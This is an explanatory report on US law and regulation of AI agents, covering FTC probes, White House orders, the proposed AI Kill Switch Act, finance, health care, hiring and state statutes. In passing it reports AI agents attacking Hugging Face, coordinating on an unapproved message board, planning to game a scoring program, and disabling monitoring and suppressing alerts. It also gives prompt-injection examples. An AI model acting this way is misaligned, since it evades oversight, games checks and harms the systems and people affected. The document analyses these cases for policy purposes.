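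Two weeks later, the Commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI about potential consumer protection violations. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined to comment further (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

According to an unnamed source quoted in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), the Commission sent each company a civil investigative demand of more than 50 pages on October 14, seeking marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The source also said that the Commission would send demands to outside AI organizations later and planned to make top executives testify.

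If that account is right, the Commission seems to be keeping both theories open. It would need the marketing materials to compare what the companies promised with what their AI agents did, and the records on incidents and safeguards could support a case about unfair practices.

A civil investigative demand is compulsory, although the Commission must go to court to enforce it if the recipient refuses to comply. It is not an accusation, because the Commission can send one to anybody who may hold relevant evidence. Headlines have named METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, but this does not show that the Commission suspects it of anything. As a nonprofit, METR is probably outside Section 5 anyway.

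An FTC order is a greater risk to OpenAI and Anthropic than a fine, because it would make later mistakes expensive and the evidence behind it could help private plaintiffs who are suing for negligence.

### The White House measures

The Trump administration calls advanced AI "super intelligence", so the phrase appears in the titles of several measures. The table compares those measures with the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would make some of the same duties mandatory.

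| Measure | Legal force | Whom it covers | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2, on hacking with AI | Binds federal agencies | Prosecutors, who must give these cases priority | Officials answer to the president; hackers face the same charges as before |
| Same order, on reviews before release | Voluntary for companies | Developers of the most capable models | No penalty |
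| Accord of September 29 | A public promise | The six companies that signed | No direct penalty, but possibly a deception case |
| Notice of October 9, on reporting and repair | A statement by officials that cites no statute | All AI companies, according to the officials | No stated penalty |
| Incident practices of October 16 | Voluntary guidance | Organizations that train and test advanced AI agents | No penalty, though a plaintiff may cite them |
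| AI Kill Switch Act | None unless Congress passes it | The largest developers | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying a shutdown order |

### The June order

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers both criminal enforcement and voluntary model reviews. It directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a crime (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026).

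The law firm Wiley's *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* lists the statutes named in the order, which cover identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud. A president cannot create crimes, and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) confirms that the order adds no criminal authority. Prosecutors must still prove the intent required by the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The order therefore matters most for criminals who deliberately send an AI agent into a bank's computers, and has little effect on a company whose agent gets in by accident.

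The order gave agencies until August 1 to design a framework through which developers could involve the government in reviewing a model before its release. According to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, the order forbids turning the framework into compulsory licensing or approval. A developer may therefore release a model without a review.

Developers that take part may not learn much. The assessments are classified, and Wilson Sonsini points out that the government will share results only "as appropriate" and has no deadline for responding. Outsiders know even less. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies, urged the administration to let policymakers see the full framework so that Congress could use it when writing laws.

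Refusing a voluntary review can still be risky for a developer, because the administration has other powers over AI companies that are legally binding. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from the office of California congressman Ted Lieu, cites his statement that the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities. A developer might reasonably agree to an early review to reduce the chance of such a restriction.

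### How a promise to the president could become deception

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Fischer and Presta report that the companies committed to four layers of controls and audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), which suggests that nobody can sue to enforce it as a contract. The administration may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

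Zweifel-Keegan argues that the Commission can enforce such commitments. The Commission has long treated broken public promises as deception. In 2014, Snapchat settled charges that it had falsely told users their messages would disappear, when recipients could save them in several ways. Snapchat had no special legal duty to make messages disappear, but it had told the public that they would, and people relied on that when deciding what to send.

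The same reasoning could apply to the accord, but the Commission would have to connect the promise to consumers. Suppose a signatory tells business customers on its website that independent auditors check every AI agent before release, as it promised the White House, but then skips the audits to meet a launch date. The statement is false, customers would probably believe it, and some would choose the product because of it. The Commission would have a strong case without proving that any AI agent had caused harm.

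A signature alone is weaker evidence. The companies made their promises to the president, and many customers may never have heard of them. Failing to keep a promise about the future also does not by itself make the promise deceptive. The Commission would need to show that the company never intended to keep the promise, had no reasonable basis for making it, or continued to advertise it after abandoning it. A vague pledge to use strong controls is harder to prove false than a pledge to hire an outside auditor every year.

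An awkward result of enforcing promises this way is that lawyers will advise companies to promise less. Detailed commitments give the Commission something to check, but it can sue a company that promises nothing only if the company's practices are unfair or it misleads people in some other way.

### The October notice on reporting

The Super Intelligence Force is a White House task force led by four officials, including Ferguson. On October 9, after Anthropic reported that a model it was testing had submitted visa applications to the State Department, the task force's leaders demanded that AI companies immediately disclose incidents and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they said. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement.

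The statement cites no statute, and Curi and colleagues found that it does not explain how the government would enforce the demand or what penalties would apply. Officials generally need authority from Congress to impose a duty on private companies, and usually have to issue a regulation. Fischer and Presta conclude that no federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI agent has broken out. Existing rules mostly apply to the victims of a breach. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents involving their own systems. That rule does not obviously cover a company whose AI agent breaks into someone else's systems.

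Companies have used this freedom to delay disclosure. Google took almost two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

The task force adopted its charter on October 15, six days after the notice. Stan reports that this started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period would end on February 12, 2027. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government about incidents.

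A company that reports nothing today therefore breaks no general federal rule, but it risks annoying officials who can open investigations and restrict exports. One of them runs the agency that has already subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that does report has to be truthful, because knowingly making a materially false statement to the federal government is a crime, even in a voluntary report.

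### What counts as an incident, and who may read the report

On October 16, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents that happen while companies train and test advanced AI agents. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions without instructions and undermines the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

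An attack that works mainly through prompt injection does not count as a control incident, because an outsider directed the AI agent. If a hidden command on a travel blog made an AI agent book the $1,400 hotel room, the booking would not count, even if it happened during testing. If the agent ignored the user's limit on its own, the booking might count. The distinction helps engineers find the cause, but the traveler loses the same amount either way.

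The agencies want companies to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the AI agents did and look for the root cause. Hoefer warns that an honest report would show what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to find out. Suppose a company reports a near-miss in March, and in June its AI agents get around the same safeguard and destroy a customer's data. The March report would be good evidence that the company could have foreseen the accident. Its lawyers may therefore want engineers to write as little as possible, even though a detailed report could help other companies prevent the same failure.

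Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software vendor's site, claims that the task force advised agencies in November to limit AI companies' regulatory liability for 12 months if they report critical incidents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relies on Reuters, describes the November 12 discussion differently, as partly about encouraging banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI. Emergent's account is too thinly sourced for a company to rely on. Even if it is accurate, advice to federal agencies would not stop an injured customer or a state attorney general from suing.

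GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that, under current arrangements, companies do not reliably report incidents or let independent investigators examine them. The public has learned of recent cases from researchers, government testers, victims and the AI companies themselves. A voluntary system adds little if a company can keep its worst incident secret, so reporting should probably be legally required, with some limit on how others can use the reports.

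### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. Like the other pending bills, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

The bill would turn two of the administration's requests into law. Developers would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including the model itself. They would also have to be able to cut off users, suspend risky uses and shut the model down completely.

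Under a proposed House bill, the secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a developer to slow, restrict or stop a model. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) lists events that could trigger an order, including loss of control, an AI system hiding its abilities or evading shutdown, and conduct that leads to at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might qualify as loss of control even if it fell far short of the damage threshold.

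A company that defied a shutdown order for 30 days could face $600 million in penalties, more than the $500 million in annual AI revenue at which the bill would generally start to apply.

A shutdown order would also harm people who had done nothing wrong. If thousands of businesses use one model to answer customers and process refunds, stopping it would interrupt all of them. The bill's graduated powers reduce this problem by letting officials restrict only the dangerous use. Foreign governments also worry that an official in Washington could switch off software their hospitals or banks depend on. Politico reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told US diplomats to push back against talk of an American "kill switch".

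The bill would do little about ordinary accidents. It generally covers models that took at least $100 million of computing power to develop, so a small vendor that builds a maintenance agent on somebody else's model would probably have no duties under it. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download can also shut down only its own service, not the copies running on other people's computers.

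## What further rules apply in finance, health care and hiring?

Banks, which are outside the FTC's authority, have their own regulators, as do brokerage firms and doctors. Those regulators can inspect a business before anything goes wrong, and some can bar people from working in the field. Employers don't need a license to hire staff, but they must obey discrimination law. A court is now considering whether a company that sells them screening software must obey it too.

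### What FINRA has told brokerage firms

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It can fine or expel member firms that break its rules, but its annual oversight reports are only advice.

FINRA's *GenAI*, the chapter on generative AI in the 2026 edition, published in December 2025, lists the risks of AI agents. An agent may act without human approval or beyond the authority its user meant to give, and it may take so many steps that nobody can explain the outcome. Another risk is a badly designed reward function, the scoring rule that developers use to train a model. For example, an agent trained to increase commissions might trade far too often in a customer's account. FINRA suggested that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, where to require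 human oversight, and how to track and restrict what the agent does.

A month later, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Ruppert described the AI agents that firms were beginning to explore. They included agents that write code, agents that look for insider trading, and "trade execution agents" that devise strategies and carry out the trades. He added that his observations created no new requirements.

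FINRA's next report, published on December 7, 2026, is more cautious. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) says that a quarter of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA's suggested safeguards include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. A firm that followed the last suggestion could not use a trade execution agent. The suggestion is not a requirement, but FINRA's examiners will probably ask a firm that ignores it to explain why.

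### Supervision and records

FINRA Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business. FINRA considers its rules technologically neutral, so they apply to an AI agent as they do to any other tool. DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) says FINRA expects firms to update their written supervisory procedures as their use of technology changes. Rule 3110 also requires each firm to put a registered principal, a manager who has passed FINRA's qualifying exams, in charge of each type of business. A principal must review the firm's securities transactions, although the firm can focus on the riskier ones.

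SEC rules require firms to record every customer order and generally keep the record for three years. The record must show the order's terms, the time and the person who entered it for the customer. If an AI agent entered the order, the firm would have to decide which person to name. The record does not have to include the reason for the trade. FINRA suggests storing prompts and outputs and noting the model version, which would help explain why the agent placed the order.

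*FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (Plyler, 2025) notes that a chatbot's output may be correspondence or a retail communication, depending on its audience, and that the firm must review it and keep it as a record accordingly. A written message sent to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a retail communication, which a principal must generally approve before use. An AI agent may therefore need no advance approval to email the same stock recommendation to 20 customers, but it does need approval to email 30.

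### Who supervises an AI agent that places a trade?

Suppose a brokerage firm lets an AI agent trade in customers' accounts. The agent misreads a news story and puts $80,000 of a retired teacher's savings into one small biotech company, a trade she never asked for.

A financial firm will have to answer to its regulators for what its AI agent does, because the agent is a tool the firm uses on an account it is responsible for. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC then fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls on its access to the market, without having to attribute any intent to the software.

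It is harder to say which person at the brokerage firm was responsible. Under FINRA Rule 3260, a firm may choose trades for a customer only if the customer has given written authority to a "stated individual", and an AI agent isn't one. The firm could name an employee, but that employee would hold the discretion only nominally, because the agent would be choosing the trades.

FINRA also requires employees to register if they are mainly responsible for designing an algorithmic trading strategy in stocks or if they supervise that work day to day. The designer is easy to identify when an employee writes the strategy, but it is unclear which employee counts as the designer if an AI agent devises a new strategy every morning using a model the firm bought from another company.

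The federal statute on failure to supervise has a similar gap. It lets the SEC punish a supervisor who fails to prevent a violation by "another person" under their supervision, but those words, like "whoever" in the CFAA, do not cover software. If no employee broke the law, the SEC would have to charge the firm directly or find a different violation by the supervisor.

Under current rules, the person responsible for an AI agent's trades is probably the principal whom the firm's written procedures put in charge of that trading. A sensible firm would name that person before the agent places its first order. It is unclear how much the principal must understand about the model, and whether checking a sample of trades afterwards is enough when the agent makes thousands a day.

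### Does the bank regulators' guidance cover AI agents?

On April 17, 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risks of the models they use. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, covers quantitative models, such as a program that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the guidance, banks should use their own risk management to choose controls for anything it doesn't cover.

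A bank might use a statistical model to estimate each customer's risk of default and an AI agent to lower some customers' credit limits based on those estimates. The guidance covers the statistical model but not the agent, even though the agent makes the change customers will notice.

The exclusion has limited effect because the guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers. Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe or unsound practices, whatever software is involved. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agentic AI.

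The OCC (2026) has since given its examiners a framework for evaluating "agentic SI", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term. The framework covers uses such as lending decisions, payments and market activities. It has sections on human control, vendor risk and documentation, and it extends model risk management to these systems. A national bank should therefore expect examiners to ask about its AI agents, although the April guidance does not help it prepare answers.

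The umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79 percent of US banks, has also published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State attorneys general want Congress to go further. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their position with that of the federal agencies, which had spent the year keeping agentic AI out of their guidance.

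### When is an AI agent a medical device?

Software is a medical device under federal law if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges that intent largely by what the maker says about the product. It reviews riskier devices before they go on sale and often chooses not to enforce the rules against low-risk software. An AI agent that only books appointments or sends bills is not a device, because Congress excluded administrative software in 2016.

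Congress also excluded some software that advises clinicians. To qualify, the software must not analyze medical images, and it must give its recommendations to a health care professional who can review the reasons independently instead of relying mainly on the software. An AI agent that reads a patient's chart and suggests a lower dose to the doctor, with its reasons, could qualify. If the agent changes the dose itself, the exclusion cannot apply, because no professional receives a recommendation. The same software may therefore become a regulated device when a hospital switches off the approval step.

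A developer may advertise a general-purpose AI agent for office work, and a hospital may then use it to adjust insulin doses. The developer will say that it never intended a medical use. The hospital may have created a medical device by setting the agent up for that purpose, although hospitals do not usually think of themselves as manufacturers.

### How HIPAA follows patient data

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) and its regulations protect patient data held by health care providers and health plans. They also bind "business associates", the companies that handle the data for those providers and plans.

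Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to phone patients and reschedule their appointments. Under HIPAA, the agent's vendor needs a contract with the clinic that limits what the vendor does with patient data. If the vendor sends the data to a model developer, those two companies generally need a similar contract. The clinic should give the agent only the information the task requires, here names, phone numbers and appointment times but not psychiatric notes. HIPAA's security rule also requires the clinic and its business associates to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, so they must keep at least a partial audit log.

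If hidden text in an email causes the agent to send a patient's file to a stranger, the clinic generally has to notify the patient within 60 days of discovering the breach. The clinic has this duty even though an outsider manipulated the agent. The patient cannot sue under HIPAA but may have a claim under state law.

These duties stop when the data leaves that chain of companies. A patient might download her test results and ask one of OpenAI's Dots to explain them. OpenAI is then working for her and not for the clinic, so HIPAA does not cover its copy, though Section 5 and state privacy laws may still apply. Many patients are unlikely to realize that HIPAA can cover a blood test when their clinic gives it to a model but not when they give it to the same model themselves.

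### Why prescribing assumes a human

States require a license to practice medicine, and licensing boards grant licenses to people who have completed the required training and exams. A board can suspend or revoke the license of a doctor who prescribes carelessly. Software cannot apply for a license, so a board cannot penalize it by taking one away.

Federal law relies on the states to decide who may prescribe drugs. A pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on the prescription of "a practitioner licensed by law" to administer it. The Healthy Technology Act, a House bill from 2025, would let AI count as such a practitioner if the state authorized it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. The bill suggests that current law does not clearly allow software to prescribe.

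### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing an exception under an agreement, announced in January 2026, with Doctronic, a health technology startup whose AI renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls this the country's first state-approved program in which an AI system can legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions.

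Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. The head of the agency that regulates the industry must also sign the agreement, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Doctronic agreement (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) therefore includes the state's professional licensing division as a party. A state office cannot waive federal law, so questions about medical devices and the federal definition of a prescriber remain.

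The trial covers 30- to 90-day refills of selected medicines that patients already take, but excludes controlled substances such as opioids. The AI Institute for Gastroenterology's *Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* says the system can approve an eligible refill without a physician's authorization, but should pass the request to a clinician if it detects a concern. Doctronic said doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI handled that class alone. The company must also report regularly to the state and meet data privacy requirements, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*.

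The agreement lasts 12 months from signing. The Institute says the trial began in October 2025, three months before the announcement. If that is right, the agreement ended in October 2026 unless the state extended it.

When the state announced the trial, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99 percent of the time. That figure is not a result of the trial, and high agreement is easy to achieve with renewals. If doctors would approve 98 of every 100 requests, a program that approved every request without reading it would agree with them 98 percent of the time, but it would miss both patients who should have stopped taking the drug. A useful result would show how often the AI catches those patients.

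Doctors on Utah's medical licensing board have objected to the trial, which the state's licensing division had approved by signing the agreement. On April 20, 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter setting out their concerns. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

One dispute is about how much patient information the AI should have. A patient's kidneys may have weakened since a doctor first prescribed a drug, making the usual dose dangerous. The patient may not think to mention this, but their electronic health record may show it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the trial should require access to such records, weighing the advantages against the information that clinicians across the country normally have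 when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair because doctors also renew prescriptions without complete information, although they, unlike the AI, risk their licenses if they do so carelessly.

If the AI wrongly renews a prescription, the patient could sue Doctronic, and the state could presumably end the company's exemption. The duties of others who handle the prescription are less clear. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* raises the questions of how pharmacists' own duty to check prescriptions applies when AI made the decision, and whether a patient can transfer the prescription to another state. A pharmacist in Idaho, for example, would have to decide whether a renewal that no doctor authorized is valid there.

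Utah has made another agreement, this one for prescription renewals in mental health care. The state justifies it partly by a shortage that, according to the Utah Department of Commerce, leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate care. The department adds that such agreements do not endorse a company's technology. The shortage is a good reason to run a trial, since some patients may otherwise go without their medicine, but it is not evidence that the AI makes safe decisions.

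### Hiring and *Mobley v. Workday*

Federal law forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex, age, disability and certain other characteristics. An employer can break the law without meaning to if its selection method has a disparate impact, meaning it excludes one group disproportionately without adequate justification. Suppose an AI agent screens applications and invites 300 of 1,000 men to interview but only 180 of 1,000 women. The women's rate is 60 percent of the men's, below the 80 percent that regulators have long used as a rough warning level. The employer would then have to show that the selection criteria were related to the job and necessary for the business, even if the agent chose them.

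*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the software company can also be liable. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies that its software discriminates and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

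Workday argued that it was not liable because it was not the employer. But the main federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* notes that she relied heavily on the software's degree of automation and decision-making. A company that sells spreadsheets would not qualify as an agent, because an employer who sorts applicants in a spreadsheet still chooses whom to reject.

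The legal agent in this theory is the company Workday, not its software, so the ruling is consistent with the rule that software is only an instrument.

*Mobley* is harder to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's decision about Comet, which treated the customer, not the developer, as the one using the tool. In *Mobley*, the developer may share its customers' liability because of what the tool does for them. The decisions differ mainly because hacking law punishes whoever accesses a computer, while discrimination law expressly covers those who act for an employer.

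The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these statutes, supported Mobley's theory in a brief. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains that the court wanted to avoid liability loopholes and that the ruling could greatly expand AI vendors' liability. Federal enforcement has become less likely since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to end disparate impact inquiries, arguing that the theory forces employers into racial balancing (Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). His order does not stop private plaintiffs such as Mobley.

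### Where the case stands

On May 16, 2025, Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which applicants aged 40 or older can join if employers rejected them through Workday's platform. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* describes this certification as preliminary. Seyfarth observes that the court gave more weight to Mobley's account of the products than to Workday's evidence. That is common at this stage and does not mean Lin has found any discrimination.

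Workday then argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination statute does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts agree, although the district court hearing Mobley's case rejected that reading in 2017. If Workday won an appeal on this point, the collective action could end without a ruling on whether a software vendor can be a legal agent.

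Lin issued another order on March 6, 2026, which Bussing summarizes as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. By early July, Lin had also denied most of Workday's latest motion to dismiss, according to *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026). The motion was largely procedural, including whether the plaintiffs had connected their claims to California (Duane Morris). The main claims are still pending, but no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated or whether the company was its customers' agent.

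A vendor's legal position may differ from one customer to another. If an employer tells an AI agent to reject everyone without a nursing license, the employer has made the decision, and the vendor has a good argument that it only supplied a tool. If the employer asks for "the best ten candidates" and the agent decides what "best" means, the vendor looks much more like a recruiter. The company that trained the underlying model is further removed, because the employer delegated nothing to it directly.

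### A responsible person, at a price

The three fields differ most in whether the law requires a particular person to be involved. A brokerage firm must have a registered principal, and a prescription normally comes from a licensed clinician. When something goes wrong, an investigator can start by asking that person what they approved. The law requires no such person in hiring. Anyone can reject a job application, so an employer can let an AI agent do it alone. Mobley has spent more than three years trying to establish who besides the employer may be responsible.

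Rules that require a human's involvement also limit what AI agents may do. A firm that needs a principal's approval for a sales email cannot hand the whole task to software, and outside a program like Utah's, letting an AI agent renew prescriptions on its own risks breaking licensing law. Bank regulators hold the bank responsible for its own controls but do not generally require a licensed person to approve each action. This gives banks more freedom to automate, but makes it harder to predict which employee will be blamed.

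Utah has tried to get around this limit by replacing the doctor's signature with an agreement between the state and a company, Doctronic. The agreement makes it clear which company regulators should question. But Doctronic accepted the terms in exchange for an exemption, and a company that needs no exemption, such as one selling hiring software, has little reason to accept similar terms.

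## Which state laws reach AI agents, and can Washington override them?

Most state AI laws don't mention AI agents. Some apply when software affects an important decision about a person, others when a company trains a very powerful model, and others when someone uses AI for a forbidden purpose. A Colorado law of the first type takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will regulate the kind of hiring software at issue in *Mobley*, along with programs that influence who gets an apartment, a loan or insurance.

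Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to screen 80 applicants for an apartment, and a family uses another to book a vacation. The main state laws would treat them differently:

| Law | In force | What triggers it | Tenant-screening agent | Travel agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | January 1, 2027 | Software materially influences a consequential decision about a person | Applies, because the list includes housing | Does not apply |
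| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | January 1, 2026 | A forbidden purpose, such as intentional discrimination | Applies only if someone meant to discriminate | Almost never applies |
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Applies only to the model's developer | Applies only to the model's developer |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Training such a model, mainly by companies with over $500 million in revenue | Applies only to the model's developer | Applies only to the model's developer |

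California's AB 316, which bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, could apply to both AI agents if they caused harm. The state's privacy rules on automated decisions apply under conditions similar to Colorado's.

### Colorado's second attempt

In 2024, Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI statute. It would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it. On April 27, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026).

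Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces Colorado's AI Act, on May 14. The new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that xAI's lawsuit was still pending and could delay the January start date.

The landlord will have to tell applicants in advance about the screening software, keep records for three years and give plain-language explanations, according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules With an ADMT*. Applicants also get the right to correct information and have a person review the decision. If the landlord told the AI agent only to "find a reliable tenant", the explanation could be hard to write, because the landlord may not know which facts the agent relied on.

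These duties depend on whether the software "materially influences" the decision. An AI agent that ranks all 80 applicants and shows the landlord the top ten has effectively rejected the other 70. If the agent only checks that forms are complete and schedules viewings, the landlord has a good argument that the law does not apply.

The travel agent falls outside the law, even if it books a $1,400 room, because it does not decide whether the family can have a home, a job or a loan. Most consumer AI agents will fall outside the law for the same reason.

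Only the state attorney general can enforce SB 26-189, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. If the landlord notified none of the 80 applicants, and a court counted each omission as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $1.6 million. A rejected applicant cannot sue under this law but can still sue under fair housing law.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). A notice tells applicants that software was involved, but it does not require anyone to check whether the software rejects qualified Black applicants more often than white ones. The law does make it harder for companies to shift the cost of discrimination, because it voids contract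 clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory acts involving this technology (Holland & Knight, 2026).

### Texas looks for a bad purpose

The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act forbids developing or deploying AI with certain aims, including encouraging someone to commit a crime, producing child sexual abuse material and unlawfully discriminating against a protected group. Under the Act, unequal results alone do not prove an intent to discriminate.

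Suppose a landlord's AI agent approves white applicants twice as often as equally reliable Black applicants because it gives too much weight to applicants' previous addresses. The Texas attorney general would need evidence that the landlord or the developer wanted that result. The law treats software only as a tool, so the agent itself can't have the required intent. A landlord who leaves the criteria entirely to the agent may therefore be harder to pursue than one who chose them.

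Companies have 60 days to correct a violation after the attorney general notifies them. If they don't, they face penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for each correctable violation and up to $200,000 for each uncorrectable one.

The act would do little about an AI agent that breaks into a computer. Its ban on encouraging crime covers AI built or deployed to influence people, and an agent that commits the intrusion itself isn't encouraging a person to commit a crime.

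### Must a developer report harm caused by its AI agent?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the developers of "frontier" models, the most powerful general-purpose ones. Both laws require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that made it similar to SB 53.

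Both laws also require developers to report a "critical safety incident". In California, any of these events qualifies:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorized access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, causing death or injury.
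- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce such behavior.

California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in a specified way, such as by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's definition is very similar, but its deadline is 72 hours.

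Most harm from AI agents is therefore not reportable. The $1,400 hotel room and the furniture chain's deleted records are far from qualifying. A screening agent could wrongly reject thousands of tenants without triggering either law.

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the provision on deception could apply. The AI agents' unapproved message board and their plan to trick the scoring program might count as deception. OpenAI could answer that its monitoring flagged suspicious activity and that cheating on a test does not show a higher risk of catastrophe. The later cases in which AI agents inside OpenAI suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring fit the provision better, but the state would still have to prove a higher risk of catastrophe.

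New York's legislature first passed a broader definition in June 2025. It covered a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if the event was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording describes the Hugging Face attack much better than the current definition does, but the amendments removed it before the law took effect.

### Why an executive order cannot repeal a state law

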